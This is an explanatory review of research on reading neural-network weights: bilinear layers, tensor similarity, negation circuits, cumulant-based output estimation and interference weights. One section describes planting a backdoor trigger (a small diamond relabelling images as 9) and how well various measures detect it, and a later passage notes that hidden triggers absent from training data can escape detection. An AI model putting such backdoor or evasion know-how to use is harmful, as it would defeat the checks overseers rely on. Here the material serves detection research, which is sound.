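Each layer needs only a few matrix multiplications, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to depth. These steps, as printed in the paper, leave out the tr(A)tr(B) term, so they give 0.71 instead of 0.58 for the example above. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used algorithms like this one in their experiments, so their reported scores probably leave out the term too.

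With more than one layer, the calculation can also miss that two networks compute the same function. The earlier two-layer network with hidden numbers x₁² − x₂² and x₁x₂ has the same output as a simpler one that squares its only hidden number, x₁² + x₂². But each hidden number in the first network has zero similarity to the one in the second, so G is zero after one layer and the final similarity is zero.

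The recursion can be a loose approximation. A similarity of 1 still guarantees that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale, but networks with a low similarity may do so too. In a summary post, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the recursion "a very tight approximation". That may be true for two checkpoints (saved copies) from a single training run, which probably organise their hidden numbers in similar ways.

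### Forgetting a digit and learning to add

Three of the four experiments used networks with a single bilinear layer, where this problem doesn't arise. In the first, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on about 73,000 house-number images from SVHN. They began with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit at a time. Once the network had learned all ten, they continued training on the same digits as a control, then removed the 9s, then put them back. Networks often lose an ability when their training data no longer includes examples of it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

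Tensor similarity for the 9 score separated the stages trained with 9s from those trained without them. The stages trained without 9s, including the one after the 9s were removed, were similar to one another and had almost nothing in common with the rest. Comparing raw weights or outputs showed this difference much less clearly. This is an easy test, though, because a network that never sees a 9 probably learns only to keep that score low, so learning to recognise 9s almost completely changes the function that computes the score.

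A harder version used a second network, trained from different random weights. Subtracting this network's table before it learned 9s from its table afterwards isolated what learning 9s had changed. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when 9s disappeared from its training and recovered when they returned. Comparing raw weights in this way works poorly because neurons in separately trained networks don't correspond to one another.

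The second experiment was addition modulo 113, a task known for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples first and learns a general rule much later. The network had 64 neurons and trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Compared by tensor similarity, its checkpoints fell into three groups, corresponding to the starting weights, the memorising network and the final solution. The function kept changing after accuracy on new pairs reached 100%, and the frequencies the network used for addition settled only near the end of training. The loss was also still falling during this time, but tensor similarity could show which checkpoints computed similar functions without anyone working out the algorithm.

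### A hidden trigger

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also planted a backdoor in an SVHN classifier. They put a small black diamond in the upper-right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9s. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing.

The score Δ measures the change between checkpoints from before and after the attack. It is the average similarity within each of the two groups minus the average similarity between the groups, so a higher score means a clearer change.

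| What they compared | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all scores | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity gave a clearer signal than any other method that didn't require knowing the trigger. The fairest figure is probably 0.24, because an investigator wouldn't know in advance to look at the 9s. The post acknowledges this and suggests tracing the change to particular scores. That would point mostly to 9, although the score for 4 also changed.

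A change in the function isn't evidence of an attack, since harmless fine-tuning would also cause one. The control stage in the forgetting experiment suggests that further training on the same data changes little, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't report Δ for a network fine-tuned on clean images for as long as the backdoored one. They also don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, which makes it hard to judge the gap between 0.15 and 0.24.

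The bigger limitation is that the method needs a clean network for comparison. A developer with saved checkpoints has one, but someone who downloads only the finished model doesn't. Training a new clean network wouldn't fully solve this, because two clean networks trained from different starting weights would also differ. Classifiers trained on many clean and tampered networks don't need a clean copy of the model under investigation.

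A small backdoor could be hard to detect even with a clean copy for comparison. If the attack adds a table one-tenth the size of the original and perpendicular to it, the plain cosine between the clean and tampered tables is still 0.995. The added table could change the answer only when a particular pattern appears, and only a similarity of exactly 1 rules out such a change.

### A small language model

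The last experiment used the two-layer bilinear attention model mentioned earlier, which has about 2.9 million parameters and was trained for five hours on 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large text collection. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared 101 checkpoints. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions, while the other methods separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's ability to complete common short sequences of tokens kept changing through most of training, which fits the tensor similarity result. The researchers did not investigate what had changed at each transition.

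One of the other methods compared outputs on Gaussian inputs. In theory, its results should closely match tensor similarity, because the exact measure is an average over Gaussian inputs, yet only one of the two showed the later periods. The recursion's missing terms, the model's final normalisation or sampling could explain the difference. Sampling could matter because two layers of bilinear attention form a polynomial of degree 25. Doubling the input can therefore multiply an output by about 34 million, so a few unusually large inputs can dominate the average. Until someone finds the reason, the extra transitions are only weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed at those points.

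### Is it really independent of data?

Tensor similarity doesn't require a dataset, but it assumes a distribution of inputs. Gaussian inputs look like static and don't resemble photographs or text.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have almost the same brightness. If one network computes x₁² and another computes x₁x₂, they agree whenever the two pixels are equal. But their tensor similarity is zero, because it is computed for independent Gaussian pixels, which are almost never equal.

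In modular addition, each number enters the network as a list of 113 values, all zero except for a single 1, so the product of any two different values from the same list is zero. Leaving biases aside, 25,312 of the 51,076 entries in each interaction matrix multiply such products. These entries, nearly half the matrix, don't affect the output for any valid input, but they still count towards the similarity.

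Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested other distributions on a toy task, finding the second-highest of four numbers. They trained five networks on each of nine distributions and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the outputs on that distribution. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It was 0.61 for the ninth, where the fourth number was always −10 and many of the weights didn't affect the answer.

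That exception is probably the case most relevant to real data. The edge pixels of MNIST digits are nearly always dark, and language uses only a tiny fraction of all possible word sequences. The toy task also had only four inputs. The networks for six of the distributions got no more than about half the answers right, because a single bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x.

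A commenter on the post objected that in a language model, much of the measured difference would come from behaviour on random strings. Someone on the project's side replied that this was "a feature (not a bug)". Counting random strings is reasonable for finding backdoors, since a trigger may well be a strange string, but it is less helpful for checking whether two models behave alike in ordinary use.

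The reply also suggested adjusting the measure with a dataset's covariance matrix, Σ. If the inputs still average zero, the average product becomes 2tr(AΣBΣ) + tr(AΣ)tr(BΣ). In the two-pixel example, a covariance matrix of all ones describes pixels that are always equal, and the similarity rises from 0 to 1. But the comparison then depends on data, and it still doesn't account for structure beyond covariance.

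### Estimating an average without sampling

A related project estimates the average output of an ordinary ReLU network from its weights. If this worked well for trained networks, it would allow similar comparisons outside polynomial models, because one could also estimate the average product of two networks' outputs.

For a bilinear layer without biases and standard Gaussian inputs, the average output is exactly tr(Q). The average is nearly as easy to compute for a first-layer ReLU neuron. If the neuron's weights are 3 and 4, its weighted sum is Gaussian with variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. The average is harder to compute for the next layer because that layer's inputs are neither Gaussian nor independent.

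In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output by passing cumulants, which summarize the distribution, through the network instead of individual inputs. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the covariances, and higher orders describe departures from a Gaussian. At each activation function, they use a polynomial approximation to calculate the cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs. Tracking more orders gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

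The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, tested this on networks with random weights. In a network n neurons wide, its best method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activations, a fixed depth and sufficiently small errors. In ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling does, according to the organisation's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

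The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs reveals almost nothing about an event with a probability of one in 500,000. Using a similar amount of computation, the method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities around that size. This could matter for safety, because a dangerous behaviour might never occur during testing.

Wu and colleagues also compared two ReLU networks without sampling. They estimated how far a small network's outputs were from those of a larger random one and trained the small network to reduce the difference. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may get worse as training moves the small network away from its random starting weights.

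Depth is also a problem, as Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges. The contest invited others to improve on the method, and its first main phase used networks with 32 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that improved forms of sampling did best. The organisers' third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at a depth of four, but at 32 it was unstable and only 1.3 times better. The leading contestants published nothing, so a better method may exist.

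AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which should suit the cumulant method better. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of a third-order estimate grows with the cube of the ratio of depth to width. By that rule, the change would make the error about 512 times smaller.

Trained networks are much harder because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that matching sampling on a trained model with just 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough".

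The organisation's broader hope rests on the matching sampling principle, introduced in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. The principle is a conjecture, still open, that some method based on a computation's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. A stronger conjecture, that such a method can always do strictly better, is very likely false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement. They verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean.

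In a comment on *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a reader suggested tensor networks as an easier test case for moving beyond random weights. The problem is already solved for one bilinear layer, since tr(Q) is exact for both trained and random weights. Adding layers makes the exact calculation much harder, because it has to cover every way of pairing the inputs. A product of four inputs has three pairings, but four bilinear layers produce products of 16 inputs, each with about two million pairings.

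## Finding circuits in bilinear language models

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one recognisable step, such as reversing a prediction after the word "not". To look for one in a bilinear layer, a researcher first needs an output direction to explain. In a language model, the researcher can use a word's score, as Pearce and colleagues did for "swim" in their earlier paper, but this captures only what the layer adds to that score directly. Much of a middle layer's output affects the prediction only through later layers, and no word in the vocabulary describes that part.

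### Features from data, interactions from weights

Pearce and colleagues get their directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. They train one SAE on a bilinear layer's inputs and another on its outputs. Each feature of the second SAE serves as an output direction, and fᵀQg measures how strongly input features f and g interact, as before.

This is a feature-anchored reading, since only the interaction strengths come from the weights. The features come from data, and people name each one by reading the text that activates it.

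Their main example is a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. It has ordinary softmax attention, with bilinear layers in place of the MLPs. To make the model easier to interpret, they also removed duplicate stories, about a fifth of the dataset, and used a small lower-case vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each SAE has 2,048 features and allows only 30 to be active on any token, so only 465 of the 2.1 million possible pairs are active per token. Many of the weak interactions in the full table may exist only because features share dimensions, a problem that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes for virtual weights in ordinary models.

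### The negation circuit

In layer 4, Pearce and colleagues found two output features that are active on words like "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The directions that these features add to the SAE's reconstruction are almost exact opposites (their cosine similarity is −0.975). In effect the layer has one signed quantity here, but an ordinary SAE needs two features to represent it because its features can't have negative activations. Riggs argues that gated layers in general favour opposite pairs like this. A gated neuron multiplies a single output vector by a number that can be positive or negative, so it can use the two signs for two things that never occur together.

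Pearce and colleagues call the first feature "not-good", after the phrase that the model is about to complete. Its strongest interactions are between two groups of input features. One group responds to negation words, and the other makes negative words more likely. Neither group interacts noticeably with itself, so the output feature needs both, like an AND gate. For example, if a sad story has made "sad" a likely next word and the text then reads "she was not", the circuit shifts the prediction towards words like "happy". One input feature for positive sentiment also appears among the strongest interactions, with the opposite sign.

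The two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, fit this description, because a product of two quantities always gives one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The two eigenvalues are equal in size if the quantities lie along perpendicular directions. To idealise the circuit, let n be the amount of negation in the input and s the amount of negative sentiment, and suppose the two eigenvectors are exactly the sum and difference of the directions for n and s, scaled to length one. The output is then 0.31(n + s)² − 0.33(n − s)².

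| Input | n | s | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negative sentiment only | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negation and positive sentiment | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

Either ingredient alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and the two terms cancel. (The paper says this about "positive" sentiment features, but it had just described the same features as negative, so "positive" is probably a slip.) In the last row, the opposite feature, "not-bad", should be active.

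To check the labels, Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvectors with two directions that don't come from an SAE. One was the difference between the model's output weights for "bad" and for "good". The other was the layer's input when the text was just the word "not". Each lined up with the matching group of input features. This makes it less likely that the circuit is an artifact of the SAE's dictionary, though I would not call it proof.

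The two main eigenvectors predict the not-good feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 over all tokens and 0.76 over the tokens where the feature is active. Squaring these correlations shows that the two eigenvectors account for 44% and 58% of the variation, respectively. The rest of the variation comes from the other 510 eigenvectors and from the SAE, which sets a feature to zero whenever 30 others are stronger.

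Pearce and colleagues say that they "cherry-pick" this circuit. With 2,048 output features in each of six layers, they had about 12,000 to choose from. The circuit also covers only one layer, so it doesn't show how earlier layers compute the sentiment of the story.

They report no experiment that changes the circuit and observes the effect on the model's predictions. Such a test would be fairly easy to design. Adding a vector a to the layer's input changes the output from xᵀQx to

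xᵀQx + 2aᵀQx + aᵀQa.

Riggs makes a similar point in the discussion under *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*. The last term depends only on the weights and the added vector, while the middle term also depends on the input. One could add the negation direction to sentences that contain no "not". In the idealised circuit, this would raise the output for a sad sentence from −0.02 to 1.24. The algebra guarantees the change within the layer, so the experiment would need to test whether the model's next word changes too.

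### Are most features this simple?

Pearce and colleagues then tested how well a few eigenvectors predict SAE features in general. The test covered the TinyStories model and two larger models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb. They used a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model and counted only the tokens on which a feature was active.

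With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Most of the poorly predicted features were never strongly active.

These correlations are much higher than chance would give. With a random 512-wide interaction matrix and Gaussian inputs, one or two eigenvectors would give a correlation of only about 0.1. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a fairer baseline, which the paper doesn't include, would be to shuffle the layer's weights and run the shuffled layer on real text.

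A correlation of 0.75 also leaves 44% of the variation unexplained, and people can't necessarily understand a feature just because it depends on only two eigenvectors. An eigenvector from a digit classifier can be displayed as an image, but one from a language model is a list of hundreds of numbers. Someone has to work out its meaning from the input features it resembles, and Pearce and colleagues show this in detail only for the negation circuit. Their conclusion that weight-based interpretability "is viable, even for large language models" goes further than this evidence.

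### The effect of training the autoencoder for longer

The result also depends on how long the SAE was trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and predicted their features from two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
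| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" measures how much of the layer's benefit to the model remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real output. The first and last SAEs are similar by the usual measures, but someone using the first would conclude that the layer's features are complicated, while someone using the last would conclude that many are simple.

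The average was still rising when the experiment ended, so nobody knows where it would level off. Even the last SAE's 0.59 is lower than the 0.65 that the main experiment reached with only one eigenvector. The most likely reason is that these dictionaries were larger, with 16 features for every dimension of the layer's output compared with four in the main experiment, and a larger dictionary probably takes longer to train.

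Pearce and colleagues interpret the effect as a hidden transition near the end of training. In the SAEs with little training, features fell into two groups, one that the eigenvectors predicted well and one they predicted badly. The badly predicted group shrank with more training. This fits the idea that many features start as arbitrary mixtures, which are good enough for reconstruction, and only later come to match something the layer computes. An arbitrary output direction combines many neurons, so its interaction matrix would have many sizeable eigenvalues.

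The SAE may instead be selecting simple features, whatever the layer is like. SAEs favour features that are rarely active but strong when active, and the square of a single match behaves this way. Each bilinear neuron also has an interaction matrix of rank at most two. If longer training aligned the SAE's features with individual neurons, two eigenvectors would predict those features well in any bilinear layer, even one with random weights. The low rank would then follow from the architecture, as it did for the single channels in the maze-playing agent.

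Two checks could help distinguish between these explanations. One is to measure how closely each feature's direction matches the output weights of a single neuron. The other is to train SAEs on a layer with shuffled weights and see whether their features also become simpler over time. Until someone runs these checks, the low-rank result should be treated as a property of a layer and a particular SAE together.

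### Features that are themselves quadratic

If the results depend this much on the dictionary, a better kind might help. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) replaces the SAE's features with quadratic ones. Each feature, or latent, multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, (lᵀx)(rᵀx), just as a bilinear neuron does. The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products of two activations, xxᵀ, instead of the activations.

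For a model 1,024 wide, that table has about a million entries per token. Dooms and Gauderis avoid building it by rewriting the squared error as

fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + ‖x‖⁴,

where f lists the latents' values and K = (LLᵀ) ⊙ (RRᵀ) records how much the latents overlap. L and R hold the vectors l and r for all the latents. This makes training cheap, at about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card for the basic version.

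To make each latent active on few tokens, they penalise its density, which is 0 when all its activity falls on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. Scaling a latent's activations by a constant doesn't change its density, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking them. They could reduce average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making the reconstruction worse.

Dooms and Gauderis tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary language model with SwiGLU layers. One version of the autoencoder passes its latents through a bottleneck, which reveals the latents that work together. They combined related latents into a single quadratic function, found its three main eigenvectors, and plotted the model's activations along them. The first digits of years formed a circle. Uses of "new" formed a triangle, with "New York", new objects and new research in different places. Another plot showed negated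 verbs.

They inspected about 50 candidates and displayed the most interesting. Most concepts looked linear, though roughly half the plots also showed some curved structure. The subspaces come solely from weights, as the paper says, but these are the autoencoder's weights, which were learned from the language model's activations. The method therefore depends on data, just as an SAE does.

In 2026, Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen 3.5, a newer model with 0.8 billion parameters. Each latent was a single square in the first version, a combination of a few squares from a shared list in the second, and could be any quadratic function in the third. Reconstruction improved with each version, as expected when latents have more freedom. Five dimensions captured most latents in the second version, but latents in the third used nearly all the available dimensions. The paper concludes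 that simple structure "does not emerge unless explicitly required". Although the kind of autoencoder and the model are different, this is another case where the choice of dictionary determines how simple the features look.

Quadratic latents would suit bilinear layers well. If the autoencoder approximates xxᵀ as a sum of tables l rᵀ, each multiplied by its latent's value, then the layer's output xᵀQx is approximately the sum of those values, each multiplied by lᵀQr. A dictionary of 2,048 latents would need 2,048 coefficients for each output, instead of one for each of 2.1 million pairs of latents. The negation circuit might need only one latent, the product of negation and sentiment, whose sign distinguishes "not good" from "not bad".

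Neither paper tries this on a bilinear language model. The latents have no cutoff, so most are slightly active on every token and the list of contributions may be long. A latent made of a single square can't distinguish a direction from its opposite, such as positive from negative sentiment. Both papers leave it to future work to test whether changing a latent changes the model's behaviour, and the first also defers tracing features through several layers.

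### Progress since the negation circuit

Nobody appears to have published a second worked-out circuit through the bilinear layers of a language model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, cites Pearce and colleagues when it mentions circuits found in a bilinear layer's weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues analysed a bilinear language model, but they acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes in a model than at identifying the components responsible. They suggest, as a next step, comparing individual paths through a deep bilinear transformer.

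One reason for the slow progress is that few people work on it. In January 2026, Riggs guessed that four or five did so full time. He was then starting to look for circuits in bilinear language models. Later that year he recommended these models to anyone studying models with fewer than a billion parameters, because they allow the full use of linear algebra. But he could not interpret one the size of GPT-2 small, and he was still finding it very hard to reverse-engineer a single language task and some toy algorithmic ones.

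Riggs concludes that if researchers can't explain how a bilinear model does a task, they are confused about something fundamental, since bilinear models should be easier to interpret. That may be right, but they could also fail because the model does the task with many small heuristics, like those Greenblatt found.

A task with known rules helps separate these possibilities. Riggs trained a bilinear model with two attention layers on an artificial language. In this language, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. Multiplying the model's input and output weights together gives a table that shows these word pairs. The language also has rules that skip over words. For example, if "beach" appeared earlier and the current word is "big", the next word is "at".

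Two of the four skipping rules showed up as positive entries in the attention weights, and the other two as negative entries. The negative entries also make the right word more likely, because the model multiplies a negative attention weight by a negative effect on the word's score. A researcher who looked only for positive entries would have missed those two rules. Riggs knew which rules to look for, and the model has no MLP layers, so this experiment doesn't yet test whether anyone could discover an unknown circuit like the one for negation.

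## Reading the weights of ordinary transformers

Most deployed language models aren't polynomial. Converting one to a polynomial changes the model, and approximating its layers with polynomials is often inaccurate. But between its nonlinear steps, every transformer only multiplies by matrices and adds, and researchers can read these linear operations from the weights. However, many of the connections they find there do nothing useful.

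### How shared space creates meaningless connections

A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one component on a later one. Elhage and colleagues used virtual weights to analyse models without MLPs. Suppose a neuron adds (1, 2) to the residual stream for each unit of its activation, and a later neuron reads the stream with weights (3, −1). The virtual weight between them is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. Calculating it requires no data, but any normalisation between the layers rescales the effect by an amount that depends on the input.

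Some virtual weights exist only because features share dimensions. Take three features, A, B and C, in a residual stream with just two dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so suppose the model spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart. A later layer has one detector per feature, which reads along that feature's direction, and the detector for A is four times as sensitive as the other two. These are the virtual weights:

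| From | To A's detector | To B's detector | To C's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |

The model needs only the three weights on the diagonal. The other six are side effects of the crowding, but one of them, the weight from B to A's detector, is twice as large as the weight from B to B's own detector. Someone who sorted B's connections by size would wrongly conclude that B's main function is to suppress A.

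Whether the −2 matters depends on the inputs. Suppose each detector applies a ReLU. When B occurs alone, A's detector receives −2 and outputs zero, as it would without the connection. When A and B occur together, A's detector outputs 2 instead of 4. If the two features never appear together in real text, the connection is harmless, but the table doesn't show whether they do.

### Scoring every connection in a tiny model

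Researchers at Anthropic studied this problem in a model small enough that they could write out every connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. The researchers left out normalisation, so the multiplied matrices are exact. They also replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a dictionary of features to predict a layer's output from its input. Multiplying the matrices between tokens, positions, features and output words gave 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the model's parameter count.

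The multiplication uses no data, but training the transcoder took about 1.6 billion sets of activations. The researchers also needed text to score the virtual weights, which they did in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. For a weight w that feeds into the score for a word, it is

½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives the word. A weight of 2 from an active token scores 0.32 if the word has a probability of 20%, but only 0.00002 if the probability is one in 100,000. A large weight can therefore be ineffective because it votes for a word that the rest of the model has already ruled out.

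*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight. For the same weight of 2 and a word the model gives a 20% probability, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.19 if the word is wrong and raises it by 1.81 if the word is right. So the weight helps on average if the word is right more than about 9.5% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating the averages takes a lot of text. Doing this for all 331 million weights would have taken too much computation, so the researchers measured helpfulness only for selected groups of weights and for random samples, using a billion tokens.

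Their main example is the token "IN". Its largest virtual weight towards an output word supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead brings up plausible capital-letter endings, such as the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE". Size was a better guide for a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights pointed to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters.

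The share of weights that count as interference depends on the definition. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% raised it. If every weight that didn't lower the loss counts as interference, the share is slightly over half. However, many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The weights that raised the loss also had weak effects, together raising it only about 8% as much as the helpful weights lowered it.

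Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million weights raised the loss, originally 3.38, by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, too many for a short explanation of a single-layer model. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better scoring rule wouldn't help much, and that the solution is to find different units to connect.

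Even if filtering removed all interference, a researcher would still have to add up all the paths into a feature before interpreting any one of them, because their effects can cancel. One feature was active on newline characters in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Position also reached the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two inputs added up to a nearly constant amount. The feature's real signal came from attention to surrounding code, and negative direct weights stopped it from responding to other kinds of white space.

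### Matching CLIP's attention heads to words

For some components, the model itself provides a dictionary. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, so one can compare a direction in its image half with the vectors for words. *From Weights to Concepts* uses this to describe attention heads without any images. Each head decides where to look in the image, which depends on the input, and what to copy from there, which a fixed matrix determines. The method reads the fixed matrix:

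1. Multiply the head's two copying matrices together and take the SVD. Each term has a pattern that the head reads, a pattern that it writes and a strength.
2. Use CLIP's final projection to move a pattern into the shared space.
3. Run CLIP's text half on a large list of words and phrases.
4. Describe the pattern as a positive combination of a few phrases, adding one phrase at a time.

The algorithm can describe a pattern with several phrases, because taking only the nearest one would lose information. If the list contains "red" and "apple" but not "red apple", for example, a pattern for red apples would get only half its description. After choosing a phrase, the algorithm looks for others that explain what is left over, and gives a bonus to phrases similar to those it has already chosen.

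The paper applies this to the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 singular vectors per head, which makes 4,096 patterns in total. The strongest pattern in one head matched "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and the strongest in another matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

These lists look more convincing than they should because the bonus favours similar phrases whatever the pattern is, so even a random direction would get a fairly tidy list. Edits give better evidence. Strengthening or weakening chosen singular vectors made the model less sensitive to misleading correlations, suppressed unsafe content and improved classification, without retraining. The edits require no images, though measuring their effects does. The paper also compared models before and after fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning mostly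 changed the strength of existing patterns instead of creating new ones.

The analysis leaves out where each head attends and everything the MLPs do. It also shares a weakness with eigenvectors. Singular vectors must be perpendicular and a head has at most 64 of them, so if it handles more concepts than that, some vectors will mix several. Language models have no image space to translate, but earlier work compared their singular vectors with the vocabulary in a similar way. According to the paper, simply listing the nearest words gave incomplete descriptions.

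### Training with most weights at zero

Another way to get fewer connections is to force most of the weights to zero during training, so that only the remaining weights need explaining. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether individual MLP weights have an explanation, using two sparse models trained by other researchers and two ordinary (dense) models.

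For each weight, they ran the model with and without it and recorded how much the prediction changed at every token. They gave a language model the passages where the weight mattered most and had it write 100 short Python functions that guess, from a token and its surroundings, whether the weight matters there. One function might check whether the token is a number from a certain list.

Each function picks the tokens where the weight should matter. To score it, they measured the loss with the weight switched off at all the other tokens, then with it switched off only at the picked tokens. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only at the picked tokens leaves the loss 0.002 too high, those tokens recover 80% of the effect. If keeping it only elsewhere leaves the loss 0.009 too high, the other tokens recover 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90%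 (100% − 10%), so this function scores 80%, above the pass mark of 75%. They rejected any function that picked more than half of all tokens.

They then tested the best function for each weight on text that wasn't used to write or choose that function. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose function passed.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Same text | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
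|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | About 99% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | About 98% | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | None | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | None | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fall from 12.0% to 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary 70-million-parameter language model, shows that a language model can easily produce an explanation that fits only the examples it was given. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the ten-sample figures are the safest to use. Single weights in dense models rarely have a large effect, so they are harder to measure, but sparse models did better even when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed.

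A passing function shows when a weight matters, but not what it does there. Most of the surviving weights also failed. Sparsely trained models also predict text less well than dense ones of the same size. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* mentions a replication by Drori, which found that the small, readable circuits in sparse models can misrepresent what the model computes. Like a bilinear transformer, a sparse model is a new model, so reading it doesn't explain the models people already use.

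### Splitting weight matrices into parts

Parameter decomposition works on an already trained model. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of outer products, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. An SVD also gives a sum of outer products, but here the parts don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. This allows parts that handle overlapping features.

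Data determines how the weights are split into parts. For any piece of text, only a few parts should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others, fully or partially, should leave the output unchanged. Removing all the others at once is not a sufficient test, because parts can cancel. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, even though each affects the score.

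Earlier versions of the method removed random combinations of parts. With 100 such pairs, removing each part with 50% probability would typically change the score by about 35, because most of the individual changes cancel. Removing only the parts that subtract would change it by 500. The new version searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage and trains the parts to withstand it.

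Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that, compared with transcoders, the method strikes a better balance between using few parts and reproducing the model's output. The parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and one concept was less likely to split into many narrow ones. The method also works on attention layers, where the parts usually span several heads. For example, one pair of parts in an attention layer detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also traced how the model chooses gendered pronouns and closes brackets.

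They then edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions. This is a proof of concept, but it shows the main advantage over SAEs and transcoders. The explanation consists of pieces of the model's own weights, so one can change a piece and put it back into the model.

Because the method relies on data, it could miss a hidden behaviour. If a secret phrase never appears in the training text, the parts that respond to it will look unnecessary, so the method may not separate them cleanly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that multiplying parts from different layers together would also produce interference, because those parts still communicate through the residual stream.

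### Are single neurons readable after all?

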